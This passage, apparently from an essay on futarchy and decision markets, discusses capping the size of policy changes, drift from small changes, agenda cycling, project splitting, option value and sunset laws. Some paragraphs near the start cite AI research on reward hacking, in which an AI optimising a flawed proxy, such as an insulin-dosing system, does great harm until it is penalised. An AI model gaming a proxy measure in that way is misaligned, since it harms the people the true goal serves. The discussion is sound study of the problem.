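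Suppose r is 0.8, and a government switches entirely to one kind of policy, which scores 1.2 standard deviations above average on the index. If a third of its past policies were of this kind, χ² is 3 − 1 = 2, and the true gain is at least 0.44. If only a tenth were of this kind, χ² is 10 − 1 = 9 and the lower bound is −0.75, so the switch might do harm. If the government has never tried this kind of policy, the theorem gives no guarantee.

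Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the worst case more exactly. Their formula,

V ≥ r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²),

gives 0.51 and −0.69 for the same two cases. Liu and colleagues also point out that where the trusted decision-maker has never acted, the true value could be arbitrarily bad. A cap on divergence would therefore block every unprecedented policy.

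Laidlaw and colleagues found that limits on outcomes work better than limits on actions. In a simulation of diabetes care, an AI system chose insulin doses using a measure of success that put too much weight on cost. The true score, in thousands, where higher is better, was −72.6 for the ordinary treatment and −599 for the system without a penalty. Penalising unusual doses gave −74.8, because small changes in dose can add up to dangerous glucose levels. Penalising unusual combinations of glucose level and dose gave −47.6, close to the −43.4 of a system trained on the true goal. This suggests measuring the size of a policy change by what happens to people rather than by how much of the law changes.

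The penalty also prevented disasters in their pandemic simulation, but the best version achieved only about a fifth of the improvement possible with the true goal. Even these figures are too favorable, because Laidlaw and colleagues, like Krakovna and colleagues, chose the penalty's strength by looking at the true score. A government can't do that if its index omits something it cares about.

### Money, budgets and people

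Governments use much simpler measures, usually to decide which policies need closer study. In the United States, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews significant regulations before they take effect. According to the EPA's *Summary of Executive Order 12866*, President Clinton's 1993 order covers rules likely to have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, as well as rules that would do material harm in other ways.

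President Biden raised the threshold to $200 million in 2023 and ordered an adjustment for GDP growth every three years. OIRA's head, Richard Revesz, said the changes would focus resources where they were most beneficial (ExecutiveGov, 2023). President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, which restored the $100 million threshold, according to Ballotpedia's *Significant rule*. OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), a list dated July 19, still uses that figure. Under the White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025), independent agencies must also submit their rules so that OIRA can decide which are significant.

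As prices rise, a fixed monetary threshold covers smaller changes in real terms, and US prices have more than doubled since 1993. Changing the threshold, however, makes years hard to compare. *Economically significant rules*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours deregulation, counts 243 planned rules above $100 million, against 222 in Biden's final year, when the threshold was $200 million. Many of the 243 would remove regulations, but they still count because the threshold, like AUP, covers changes in either direction.

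To compare the measures, suppose a city of a million people has a budget of $2 billion a year. One proposal would let landlords evict tenants without giving a reason. The other would have the city buy the offices it now rents.

| Measure | Eviction law | Buying the offices |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $20 million a year in measured effects | $300 million once |
| Share of one year's budget | 0.005% | 15% |
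| People affected | 400,000 tenants | 3,000 staff, who keep the same desks |

The eviction law looks like the smaller change when measured by money or share of budget, although it could transform many tenants' lives. The US rule might still cover it under the clause on material harm, but someone would have to judge what counts as material.

Counting people ranks these two policies correctly but misses how much each person gains or loses. Raising bus fares by one cent affects far more people than closing a dialysis clinic with 200 patients. The count also depends on what "affected" means. If landlords used the new law to evict 5,000 tenants a year, counting only those evicted would give 5,000 instead of 400,000. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the narrower approach for AI systems, subtracting a penalty proportional to the rate of harm compared with a reference action.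 A city that did the same would ignore policies that change many lives for the better, and might miss tenants who kept their homes but feared eviction.

### Forecasting the size in a market

A decision market could forecast a policy's size along with its benefit. Traders would bet on rents, the number of homes and the number of people who move, with and without the policy. The city would then put the differences on a common scale and add them up. One advantage is that the proposer wouldn't get to estimate the proposal's size.

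Noise is a bigger problem here than in a forecast of benefit, because positive and negative errors no longer cancel out. Suppose the city tracks 20 indicators, and the gap for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. A policy that changes nothing will then have an average measured size of 16 points. Using only a few heavily traded markets would reduce the noise, but would miss more of the policy's effects.

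The method can also miss a large change if nobody knows its direction. If a policy is equally likely to raise or lower rents by $100, the average forecast does not change. Range contracts might reveal the wider spread of outcomes, though not the spread of the policy's effect.

Markets are even less suited to AUP. A city can measure how much green space it has in ten years, but not how much it could have had if its government had pursued only that goal. Traders could come closer by forecasting how much green space the city will have if the Green Party wins the next election, but the market would refund their bets if the party lost.

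Once a policy's measured size affects its approval, proposers and opponents have a reason to manipulate the measurement. Suppose a policy may raise the average monthly rent by at most $100, and traders expect rent of $1,000 without the eviction law and $1,150 with it. Landlords could buy contracts in the rejection market until the price reached $1,050, narrowing the gap to $100. Opponents of a milder law, under which traders expect rent of $1,060, could buy in the adoption market until the price was just above $1,100. As with manipulated forecasts of benefit, either side would get a refund if its plan worked.

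A proposer can also exploit the choice of baseline. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme for pricing the risks of AI agents' actions in which the contract specifies the do-nothing action, so the operator cannot pick a more favorable one after seeing the price. A city should likewise fix its baseline, indicators and dates before anyone submits a proposal.

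But if the indicators are fixed, proposers know which effects will count. If the list includes rents and homes but not friendships between neighbours, a proposal that scatters a community into similar flats will be measured as a small change. The city could publish a long list and draw a few indicators at random after each proposal arrives. Turner and colleagues' success with random goals gives this some support, although their robots were not trying to get around the penalty. The draw would make it harder to design a policy around the measure, but it would still miss effects that are not on the list.

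## How small approved changes add up

A step-size cap limits each policy separately, so it doesn't limit what a hundred policies do together. Suppose each approved policy destroys 0.2% of a region's remaining wetlands, which the official index doesn't measure. Hardly anyone would notice one such loss, but after a hundred policies only about 82% of the wetlands (0.998^100) would be left.

Small errors add up much more slowly if they have no consistent direction. Suppose each policy changes an omitted value by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point, and is as likely to raise it as to lower it. The standard deviation of the total after n policies is √n points, or 10 points after a hundred. If each policy also lowers the value by 0.2 points on average, the average total loss after a hundred policies is 20 points. A single policy then has a 58% chance of lowering the value, but a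 hundred policies have a 98% chance of lowering it overall.

Choosing proposals by an incomplete index can produce a steady bias of this kind even if the average proposal does no harm. Suppose proposals' effects on the index and on the omitted value both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 point, with a correlation of −0.25. Proposals that raise the index raise it by 0.8 points on average and lower the omitted value by 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 points. If a government considers 200 proposals and adopts the roughly 100 that raise the index, the index gains about 80 points and the omitted value loses about 20. This trade is worthwhile unless a point of the omitted value is worth more than four index points, which could become true as the wetlands shrink.

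An adoption margin slows the drift only by reducing the number of policies adopted. With a margin of 1.5 points, about 13 of the 200 proposals pass. The index gains 26 points and the omitted value loses 6.5, so the index still gains four points for every point the omitted value loses.

### Baselines that move

A stepwise baseline resets after every policy, so it cannot be used to measure how far a city has drifted from its starting point. A hundred changes of size 1 could leave the city 100 units away or back where it started, and the recorded sizes would be the same in both cases.

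In the earlier fertiliser example, a cap of 5 would block one subsidy that raised the index by 10 points but allow ten that each raised it by 1 point. If the harm to the river depends on the total, the first small subsidy has a net benefit of 0.9 points, the fifth 0.1 and the tenth −0.9, and the net benefit of all ten together is zero.

People's baselines move too. The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly argued in 1995 that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal, so a long collapse looks like a series of modest declines. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies that compared older and younger people's perceptions of the environment. Of the 64 measures that pointed clearly one way, 55 showed older people with higher baselines, though this count includes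 differences regardless of their size or statistical significance. Soga and Gaston also think some fisheries studies that found no difference may have gone unpublished. In one of the reviewed studies, from Italy, the youngest generation of fishers thought fishing had depleted over 80% fewer seabed species than the oldest did.

If ten policies a year each destroy 0.2% of the remaining wetlands, 45% will disappear during a legislator's 30-year career, and about a sixth of the original wetlands will remain after three such careers. Each successor may take what is left as normal. This weakens the theoretical case for small steps, which relies on people noticing what the index omits and revising it.

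### How one law makes the next easier

People who would reject three laws as a package may accept them one at a time. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, Volokh (2003) explains that voters and journalists save their attention for big changes, often defer to experts on small ones, and may not want to look like extremists by fighting over them. On the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he calls this process plausible but far from certain, because a law's opponents can be more insistent than its supporters.

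Traders have a financial reason to study small changes, though correcting a small pricing error earns little. Some of Volokh's other mechanisms would work even if forecasts were perfect. For example, gun registration makes confiscation easier because the government knows which houses to search. Similarly, suppose face recognition would raise a city's index by 2 points, but installing the cameras it needs would lower the index by 1.5. The net gain of 0.5 points is below the required margin of 1.5, so the proposal fails. If the city has already installed cameras for a congestion charge, the gain is 2 points and face recognition passes.

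A law can also change who has political power, and so who defines the index. In another of Volokh's examples, half of the public own guns. Eighty percent of owners and 25% of non-owners oppose a handgun ban, for a total of 52.5% of the public. If a costly training requirement reduces owners to 40% of the public, total opposition falls to 47%, even if the rates within each group stay the same.

### McKelvey's theorem

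Majority voting can also produce an outcome nobody wants. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) give an example with three voters and four policies, relabelled here, in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, an earlier version of their paper on agenda setters.

| Voter | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | D | C | B |
| 2 | C | B | A | D |
| 3 | B | A | D | C |

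Suppose three voters start with option A. A majority prefers B to A, then C to B, then D to C. Each change passes two to one, but all three voters like D less than A.

When policies differ in more than one dimension, such as the tax rate and the share of spending that goes to schools, a series of majority votes can generally lead from almost any policy to almost any other. The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed this in 1976. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey 1979) extended the result to voters with almost any continuous preferences, as long as no two voters' preferences coincide locally.

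The exception is when there is a policy that no alternative can beat in a majority vote. *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations* (Bhattacharya and Ciardiello, 2026) considers an even number of voters who prefer policies closer to their own ideal. It proves that if there is exactly one unbeatable policy, and it isn't at the edge of the possible range, a series of majority votes can lead to it from any starting policy.

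McKelvey's theorem shows that a path exists, but someone has to find it, and it may be very long. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) uses a circle called the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half the voters' ideal points on either side. Its radius, r, measures how far voters are from having a stable policy. One vote can move policy at most 2r further from the yolk's centre. If r is 1, moving from 10 units away to 30 takes at least ten votes, or at least 67 if each proposal must also be within 6 units of current policy. Feld and colleagues add that an agenda setter has even less power if voters refuse proposals they only barely prefer. Caps and margins therefore both give some protection against this kind of wandering.

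A decision market that maximizes one fixed index avoids these cycles if its forecasts are accurate and outside conditions stay the same. Every adopted policy raises the index, so the market never returns to a policy it has replaced. Suppose the index gives a policy four points each time a voter ranks it first, three for second, two for third and one for last. Policy A scores 9, B scores 8, C scores 7 and D scores 6, so the market keeps A.

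This does not stop drift in values the index omits. If it omits wetlands, for example, a policy can raise the index whether it destroys them or restores them. Legislators can also change the index. If they redefined it before each decision to match the current majority's ranking, the market could still go from A to D. Hanson concedes that democracies may cycle less in practice because voters are ignorant, and that futarchy could increase cycling by informing them. He suggests more stable institutions, such as large legislatures whose members have staggered terms.

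### Bundling and splitting

Margins encourage people to combine small measures, as Hanson recommends for changes too small to price, while caps encourage them to split large ones. For example, a city might require a forecast gain of at least 1.5 points and allow a maximum size of 2 units.

| Proposal | Forecast gain | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One street repair scheme | 0.5 | 0.4 | Fails the margin |
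| Four repair schemes | 2.0 | 1.6 | Passes |
| Four repair schemes and a wasteful contract | 1.6 | 2.0 | Passes |
| A housing reform | 6.0 | 5.0 | Exceeds the cap |
| One third of the housing reform | 2.0 | 1.7 | Passes |

Bundling the repair schemes is useful, but it leaves room for a contract that lowers the index by 0.4 points. A rival could offer the same schemes without the contract. But once the bundle has passed, repealing the contract would raise the index by only 0.4 points, which is too little to clear the margin. Ali and colleagues find another danger in legislatures, where an agenda setter can gain power by adding other issues to a simple decision, even issues that everyone considers settled.

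Splitting the housing reform into three steps lets all of it pass despite the cap. Under Hanson's illustrative rules, the proposer would also collect the $1 million reward three times instead of once.

If proposers can divide and combine measures freely, they can fill each package up to the cap. A package of size 2 needs a gain of 1.5 points, so the two rules together require little more than 0.75 points of gain per unit of size. The rules don't limit the total size of the changes that can be approved.

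### Cumulative budgets and rolling limits

The most direct remedy is a fixed anchor with a cumulative budget. For example, the city could record the state of its wetlands in 2026 and limit how far policies may move them from there in total. Such a budget can catch steady drift while allowing most random variation. Suppose the budget is 20 points in the example with random errors of 1 point. After a hundred policies, the omitted value has only about a 5% chance of being more than 20 points from the anchor if there is no bias, but about a 50% chance if each policy also causes a steady loss of 0.2 points.

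The city has to measure the wetlands, but it doesn't have to decide how many index points they are worth. Volokh's argument about constitutional rights suggests that a firm limit may also make people more willing to accept small burdens, because it rules out large ones.

A budget also encourages proposers to rush, because early policies can use it up before better ones are proposed. The city could let restoration projects add to the budget, or ration it by year. It would also need to separate the effects of policy from those of drought, for instance by adding up the forecast losses from each policy. But if each forecast has an independent error of 1 point, the total for a hundred policies has an error of about 10 points.

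The budget works only if officials keep a running total. Brodies' *Environmental impact assessment recent caselaw on the project and cumulative assessment* describes a British legal challenge to three schemes. Officials had compared each scheme's carbon emissions separately with the national carbon budget. The court accepted this as logically coherent, partly because scientific guidance advised against combining them. But if each scheme used 0.01% of the budget, 20,000 schemes would use twice the budget even though each looked negligible on its own.

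A rolling limit covers only recent changes, so it doesn't cap total change over time. Ireland had such a limit for new forests. According to the CJEU's judgment in *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), a landowner needed an environmental assessment if the new planting, together with adjacent planting in the previous three years, exceeded 70 hectares. A landowner could therefore plant 70 hectares about every three years, or about 700 hectares in 30 years, without an assessment.

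The limit also applied separately to each developer. The European Commission argued that several developers could together plant an entire conservation area without an assessment. It cited planting on Pettigo Plateau, a blanket bog of about 2,097 hectares, where no single project had exceeded the limit. Thirty developers planting 70 hectares each could have covered the whole bog.

### Splitting projects to avoid environmental review

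The European court ruled that a country that uses a size threshold must also make sure developers can't get around the law by splitting projects. It also ruled that thresholds must take account of a project's nature and location, and that the Commission could challenge a defective law before any damage occurred.

National courts have sometimes enforced this principle. Estates Gazette's *Environmental impact assessment and artificial project splitting* describes a 2013 English case about a biomass plant and a heat and power plant, about a kilometre apart and to be linked by an underground gas pipe. The Court of Appeal held that the council should have treated them as one project. But Brodies calls a more recent finding of "salami-slicing" a rare example. *Project splitting in environmental impact assessment* (2016), which focuses on Spain, concludes that splitting is much more common than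 people generally accept.

American law has a similar doctrine against segmentation, meant to stop agencies from dividing a project to avoid studying its combined effects. Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, in *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, found four segmentation claims in that year's federal appeals decisions, and the agencies won all four. In one, the court let regulators treat replacement gas compressors as separate from the project under review. Four cases are too few to show how often developers split projects, and some of the projects may really have been separate.

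The doctrine is also getting weaker. In May 2025, the Supreme Court held in *Seven County* that agencies need not study the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place, as Kranz and Perls explain in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (2025). Mondaq's *Supreme Court Limits Scope of Environmental Review Under NEPA* (2025) notes a possible exception for projects closely connected in time and place, though courts would still defer to the agency's judgment about the connection. *NEPA's Shrinking Horizon* argues that the ruling erodes the analysis of cumulative effects. The government also finalized its repeal of the government-wide review regulations in January 2026, according to Global ELR's *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2026).

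Proposers would probably split large projects into smaller ones more often in a decision market than under environmental review, because a cap blocks a large proposal completely, while review mostly adds cost and delay. The market's organisers could avoid arguments about whether two proposals are really one by keeping a separate budget for each place and indicator. Every policy that drained part of a bog would then count against that bog's budget, whoever proposed it.

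### Reviewing the whole

Periodic reviews can catch losses that no budget covers. Every ten years, for example, a citizens' panel could compare the region with its condition at the anchor date and ask whether people would have accepted all the changes as a single package. The panel couldn't answer this from market prices, which reflect only the index.

Frequent reviews would have trouble distinguishing drift from noise. With ten policies a year and a steady loss of 0.2 points each, the drift after one year is 2 points and the standard deviation of the random errors is about 3. After ten years, the drift is 20 points and the standard deviation is 10. Each review should also compare the region with the original anchor, because comparing it only with its condition at the previous review would let the baseline shift again. The panel would need old maps, catch records and photographs, because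 many of its members would be too young to remember the region as it was.

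## The value of being able to reverse a policy

A periodic review that shows a region has drained too many wetlands helps little if nobody can restore them. When a policy is hard to undo and people expect to learn more about it, waiting has a value that the policy's average forecast leaves out. Economists call the part that comes from learning "quasi-option value."

Suppose a completely irreversible policy has a 60% chance of gaining 10 points and a 40% chance of losing 12. Adopting it now is worth

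0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2 points.

A study will show within a year which outcome to expect, and the government counts a point next year as 0.9 of a point today. If it waits, it will adopt the policy only if the study is favourable, so waiting is worth

0.9 × 0.6 × 10 = 5.4 points.

Even without the study, the government could adopt the policy next year, which would be worth 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 points. The remaining 4.32 points are the quasi-option value, which equals the loss the study lets the government avoid (0.9 × 0.4 × 12).

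### Where the value comes from

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry in the same year, showed that this value exists whenever development is irreversible and better information is on its way. Let A be the discounted value of adopting a policy next year and N the value of never adopting it. Then

quasi-option value = E[max(A, N)] − max(E[A], E[N]).

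The first term is the average result of choosing after learning the answer, and the second is the result of choosing before learning it. The difference cannot be negative, because someone who knows the answer can always make the choice they would have made without it.

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, calls the 1.08 points the simple option value, and shows that a government should act now only if the policy's expected value exceeds the two option values combined. Here the expected value is 1.2 points and the option values total 5.4. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, puts the rule another way, saying that a business should invest only when it would lose more by waiting than the information is worth. In the example, waiting a year loses 0.12 points, and the information is worth 4.32. Acting now would be justified only if the favourable outcome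 were worth more than 80 points, instead of 10.

The economist Michael Hanemann clarified that quasi-option value is the value of information to someone who has already decided to wait. A government that expected no study would adopt the policy now, for a gain of 1.2 points. A study would raise this gain to 5.4 points, so the study is worth 4.2 points, slightly less than the quasi-option value. If acting now were best even with a study expected, the study would be worth nothing to the government, but the quasi-option value would still be positive.

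In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) apply the idea to a wild relative of corn from the mountains of Mexico, which grows back every year and resists several viruses. In their partly hypothetical example, preserving its habitat has a 25% chance of ever paying off. The average future benefit is $0.76 billion from preservation and $3.11 billion from development. The option value is still $0.33 billion, so immediate development makes sense only if its current benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that amount.

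### Dixit and Pindyck's investment rule

The usual rule for investment is to go ahead if a project's expected benefits exceed its costs. *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, explains why this is too lax for projects that a company can delay but not undo. In one of its examples, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for $200 now, and from next year it will sell for either $300 or $100 forever, with equal probability. The interest rate is 10%.

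*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) calculates that building now has an expected net value of $600, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773. The company should therefore wait, even though the factory looks profitable. If the price could still rise or fall by half, the usual rule would favour building at any current price above about $145, but the option to wait raises the threshold for building now to about $249.

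Dixit and Pindyck define option value as the gain from being able to wait, compared with having to invest now or never. This gain is $173 for the factory and 4.2 points for the policy. The factory's quasi-option value is $227, which is the gain from waiting to learn, compared with a firm plan to build next year at any price. The company will reach the same decision with either measure if it uses that measure's own decision rule.

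### When learning is no reason for caution

In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein gave a general condition for when expecting to learn more should change today's decision. Let a be the size of the policy today, p the beliefs people will hold once they have learned more, and J(a, p) the best expected result they can then achieve. More precise information raises the best a if the slope of J with respect to a is a convex function of p, and lowers it if the slope is concave. This is because more precise information spreads out the beliefs people may end up with, which raises the average of a convex function and lowers that of a concave one.

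In *Option Value and Flexibility*, Salanié and Treich (2009) show that for most payoff functions the effect can be positive or negative, depending on the details. The classic result relies on a hard constraint, such as being unable to replant a forest. It can disappear if people can reverse a decision at a cost that rises smoothly.

Suppose each unit of a city's bus programme will be worth either 3 points or −1 point, with equal probability, and changing the programme's size later reduces the total by the square of the change. Once the city learns the value, its best adjustment is to add 1.5 units or cut 0.5, whatever the starting size. Learning is worth 1 point at any starting size, so it gives the city no reason to start small. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for caution holds more widely than economists had recognised, including whenever information is worth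 more to people who have kept more flexibility, but that it fails if people strongly prefer to keep their consumption steady over time.

Risk aversion can also weaken the case for holding back now. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) consider a product that may turn out to be toxic. They find that expected scientific progress justifies using less of it now only if people's prudence is more than twice their absolute risk aversion. (Prudence measures how much extra people save when the future becomes more uncertain.) In a common model of preferences with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, prudence is only 1.5 times absolute risk aversion. Such people expect science to help them manage the danger later, so they have less reason to limit their use today.

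Waiting is also useful only if people can learn something in the meantime. The OECD lists the opportunity to learn as a third requirement, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) accept that the case for some development becomes stronger if only development produces the information. For example, an oil company learns what is under the seabed by drilling test wells. Fisher and Hanemann think such cases are less common for environmental harms, because biologists can study a forest's plants without anyone cutting it down.

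Suppose the only way to learn whether the irreversible policy gains 10 points or loses 12 is to adopt it. Adopting it in a tenth of the country now, and in the rest next year if it works, is worth 4.98 points, with 0.12 from the first tenth and 4.86 from the rest. Adopting it everywhere now is worth 1.2 points, and waiting a year without learning anything is worth 1.08.

### When delay is irreversible too

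A city is considering closing a chemical works that may be killing a lake. There is a 60% chance that the works is to blame, in which case closing it now gains 10 points. Otherwise closing it loses 12 points, and the works could not reopen because its workers and customers would have gone. The numbers are the same as before, but now part of the lake may die for good while the city waits for a study.

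If a year's delay reduces the possible gain from 10 points to 5, waiting is worth 2.7 points and is still better than closing the works now. If delay reduces the gain to 2 points, waiting is worth only 1.08 points and the city should close the works immediately. But if the city could protect the lake during the study by halting production for a year, and would lose 2 points by doing so, the temporary halt would be worth a net 3.4 points.

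Climate policy poses the same dilemma on a much larger scale. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes one reason to emit less now, to avoid permanent damage, and one reason to invest less in pollution control, because the equipment may turn out to be a waste. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one. Like halting production at the chemical works, a temporary tax reduces harm without a permanent commitment.

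Economists disagree about whether the irreversibility of climate policy or of environmental damage matters more. Sims argues in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that sunk costs and inflexible politics often have a larger effect than environmental damage, and so favour delay. Saphores and Carr find no simple answer when environmental uncertainty is small, but conclude that countries should cut emissions at once when it is large enough. A rule that always treats "do nothing" as the reversible option would therefore be wrong for climate policy.

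### Does the market price already include it?

Prices in a decision market can include the value of waiting without a special rule, because the government can still adopt a proposal next year if it is rejected today. Suppose the index will be 100 if the government never adopts the irreversible policy, and the contracts cover enough years to include later gains, discounted at the same rate. The adoption price is then 101.2. If traders expect the policy to be proposed again and approved by the market after a favourable study, the rejection price is 105.4, so the policy fails by 4.2 points even if the rule requires no margin.

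Adding the quasi-option value as a margin would count it twice. Suppose another policy has a 95% chance of gaining 10 points and a 5% chance of losing 12. Adopting it now is worth 8.9 points. Waiting a year is worth 8.55, which already includes a quasi-option value of 0.54. The gap of 0.35 correctly favours acting now, but a margin of 0.54 would block the policy. Fisher and Hanemann make the same point about cost-benefit analysis. They treat quasi-option value as a correction for analyses that ignore future learning, not as a separate benefit in those that already allow for it.

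The rejection price includes the value of waiting only if traders expect the government to return to the policy. If they think there is just a 20% chance that anyone will pay to propose the first policy again, the rejection price is 101.08 and the policy passes. That is the right decision if the government would otherwise forget about the policy, but waiving the fee for a second proposal would be better. The government could also list waiting as a third option, so that traders price the delay directly. Hanson suggested this option as a remedy for decision selection bias.

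None of this counts what people may learn about omitted values. Suppose a dam would certainly raise the index by 3 points. It would also change the valley's wildlife, which the index omits, for a gain or loss worth 8 points with equal probability. Biologists need three years to find out which. Building the dam now is worth 3 points on average. Waiting, and building it only if the wildlife would benefit, is worth

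0.9³ × 0.5 × (3 + 8) = 4.01 points.

The market would still approve the dam immediately. On the index, building now is worth 3 points and waiting only 1.09, because half the time the government would cancel the dam after seeing the biologists' findings. The more reliably the government acts on what it learns about wildlife, the less traders value waiting. The prices leave out 0.9³ × 0.5 × 8 = 2.92 points of expected wildlife value, which is more than the 1.91-point gap between building now and waiting.

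Waiting helps here only if someone can act on the findings, perhaps legislators who would add wildlife to the index. Otherwise the market would approve the dam in three years anyway, and the delay would achieve nothing. Hanson's veto market would not help if its traders expected the index to stay the same for the next year.

### A reversibility premium

The dam example suggests a premium that the government could add to the required margin:

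premium = 0.9^T × q × h × K.

K is the harm that would remain after the policy is reversed, plus any new harm from the reversal. It counts only harm that the index omits, because the adoption price already includes the harm that the index measures. T is the number of years people need to learn whether the policy is a mistake, q is the chance that they will learn this without adopting it, and h is the chance that the policy will prove to be a mistake. For the dam, K is 8, T is 3, q is 1 and h is 0.5, which gives 2.92.

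The table assumes a 30% chance that the answer will be yes.

| Policy | Cost of undoing (K) | Chance of learning (q) | Years to learn (T) | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion charge | 0.5 | 90% | 1 | 0.12 |
| Draining a wetland | 8 | 90% | 3 | 1.57 |
| Draining a wetland, slow research | 8 | 90% | 20 | 0.26 |
| Draining a wetland, little research | 8 | 10% | 3 | 0.17 |

The low premiums in the last two rows mean that waiting for information is a poor way to protect the wetland, and that a limit on total losses would work better. They do not mean that draining it is safe. Funding the research in the last row would make waiting more useful and raise the premium to 1.57.

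The formula covers only the value of learning. If the average omitted effect is harmful, the government should count that harm separately, as part of the cost of change in the margin formula. It should also subtract from the premium any lasting omitted harm that delay would cause, which could make the premium negative for a policy that saves a dying lake.

K is the hardest number to estimate. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein 2008) points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on how far the effects would fade on their own and how far people could reverse them. Measures of reachability could help rank policies by how hard they are to undo physically. K should also reflect the political chance of repeal.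 If repealing a policy would leave 2 points of harm, keeping it would cause 8, and a later government has only an even chance of repealing it, K is 5.

Fisher and Hanemann's 1989 paper suggests estimating the overall value of learning by asking the decision-maker. A citizens' panel could say how much it would pay to get information about the wetland before the final decision, assuming nobody had drained it yet. The panel might give a different amount if asked how much compensation it would want for going without the information.

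Some policies work only because they are hard to reverse. A company may not build a wind farm if the next government can easily cancel the payments it was promised. Hanson acknowledges that futarchy does not solve this commitment problem, and warns that stronger commitments could let earlier generations take advantage of later ones. If the index measures the investment lost because a policy is easy to reverse, traders will account for that loss, so the government doesn't need to reduce the premium for it.

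## Sunset clauses and pilot programs in practice

A government can try to keep a policy reversible by giving it an expiry date, or sunset clause, or by testing it on a small scale first. Neither guarantees that a bad policy will end. Suppose a city subsidises new houses on a flood plain for five years. The subsidy is legally reversible because it expires automatically, but it is hard to reverse in practice because the city can't easily remove 2,000 houses and restore the water meadow. It may also be politically irreversible, because builders and residents will lobby for another five years of subsidy and probably for flood walls. A reversibility premium based only on the legal expiry date would be much too low.

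### What an expiry date changes

An expiry date changes the default from keeping a policy to ending it. Suppose a city's decision market requires a forecast gain of at least 1 point for any change, and the city reviews a policy after five years. If the policy expires at that review, renewal must meet the 1-point margin, whereas without an expiry date the policy would continue unless repeal met it.

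| Forecast effect of keeping the policy | Permanent policy | Policy with an expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of 1 point or more | Market repeals it | Lapses |
| Anything in between | Stays | Lapses |
| Gain of 1 point or more | Stays | Market renews it |

The expiry date matters only in the middle row. It would end the wasteful contract that passed in a bundle with street repairs, although repealing that contract would gain only 0.4 points. But it would also end a policy that still raises the index by 0.5 points. Without a margin, the date would matter mainly when nobody made a proposal. Under Hanson's illustrative rules, someone would have to pay $100,000 to propose a renewal, so a good policy could lapse because it had no rich sponsor. The city could avoid that by opening a market on every expiring policy.

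### The case for temporary laws

*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) shows that American legislators have used expiry dates since colonial times. Alexander Hamilton defended the constitution's two-year limit on army funding because it would force Congress to debate the army again and give opponents a chance to warn the public. Thomas Jefferson argued that every law and constitution naturally expires after 19 years.

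Gersen argues that because blocking a repeal is easier than passing a law, an expiry date moves the hard work from a law's opponents to its supporters. It may not increase the total effort spent on lawmaking, because opponents have little reason to fight for repeal in year two if the law will lapse in year three.

The second decision can also draw on better information. This helps most when the first decision is likely to be wrong, for instance just after a new danger has frightened the public. Lobbyists who have to come back in five years have more reason to be honest, since legislators can punish them for misleading claims. Venture capitalists similarly fund young companies in stages and can stop at each one.

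Gersen accepts that an expiry date adds work but little information if the first decision was probably right. Legislators may also examine a law less carefully because it is temporary. Kysar (2011) is more critical, arguing in *Lasting legislation* that expiry dates lack the benefits their supporters claim and harm the political process.

Some of these benefits would be smaller in a decision market. Traders lose money if they overreact to a frightening event, and anyone who pays the fee can propose a repeal at any time. The strongest remaining reason for an expiry date is that the margin protects a mediocre policy once it is in force.

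### What happened to the state sunset laws

Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976. Sunset laws set dates on which state agencies close unless legislators review and renew them. McMurtry's *Federal Sunset Proposals* (2002) reports that 36 states had some version by 1982. By 1990, 12 of them had stopped using it, because reviews took time and money, interest groups lobbied hard, few citizens took part and fewer agencies closed than people had hoped. McMurtry counted at least 18 active laws in 2002. The Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006) reports that South Carolina ended its programme in 1998 after finding that reviews cost far more than they brought in.

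Sunset laws closed 271 agencies in the first six years and a total of 325 by January 1989, according to surveys Daniels cites in *Termination, Innovation and the American States*, so the pace fell sharply after 1982. Florida closed 90 agencies and created 104 new ones. Most of the states that dropped their sunset laws had part-time legislators who had few professional staff and struggled to do the reviews. Illinois, an exception, had closed 50 agencies before it dropped its law.

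Texas has one of the more successful sunset programmes. The Texas Sunset Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* lists 603 reviews since 1977. Legislators abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright (7% of the reviews) and another 54 while transferring or merging their work. The second group now includes the Texas Lottery Commission, which legislators abolished in 2025 by declining to pass a bill to continue it. Another department took over the lottery.

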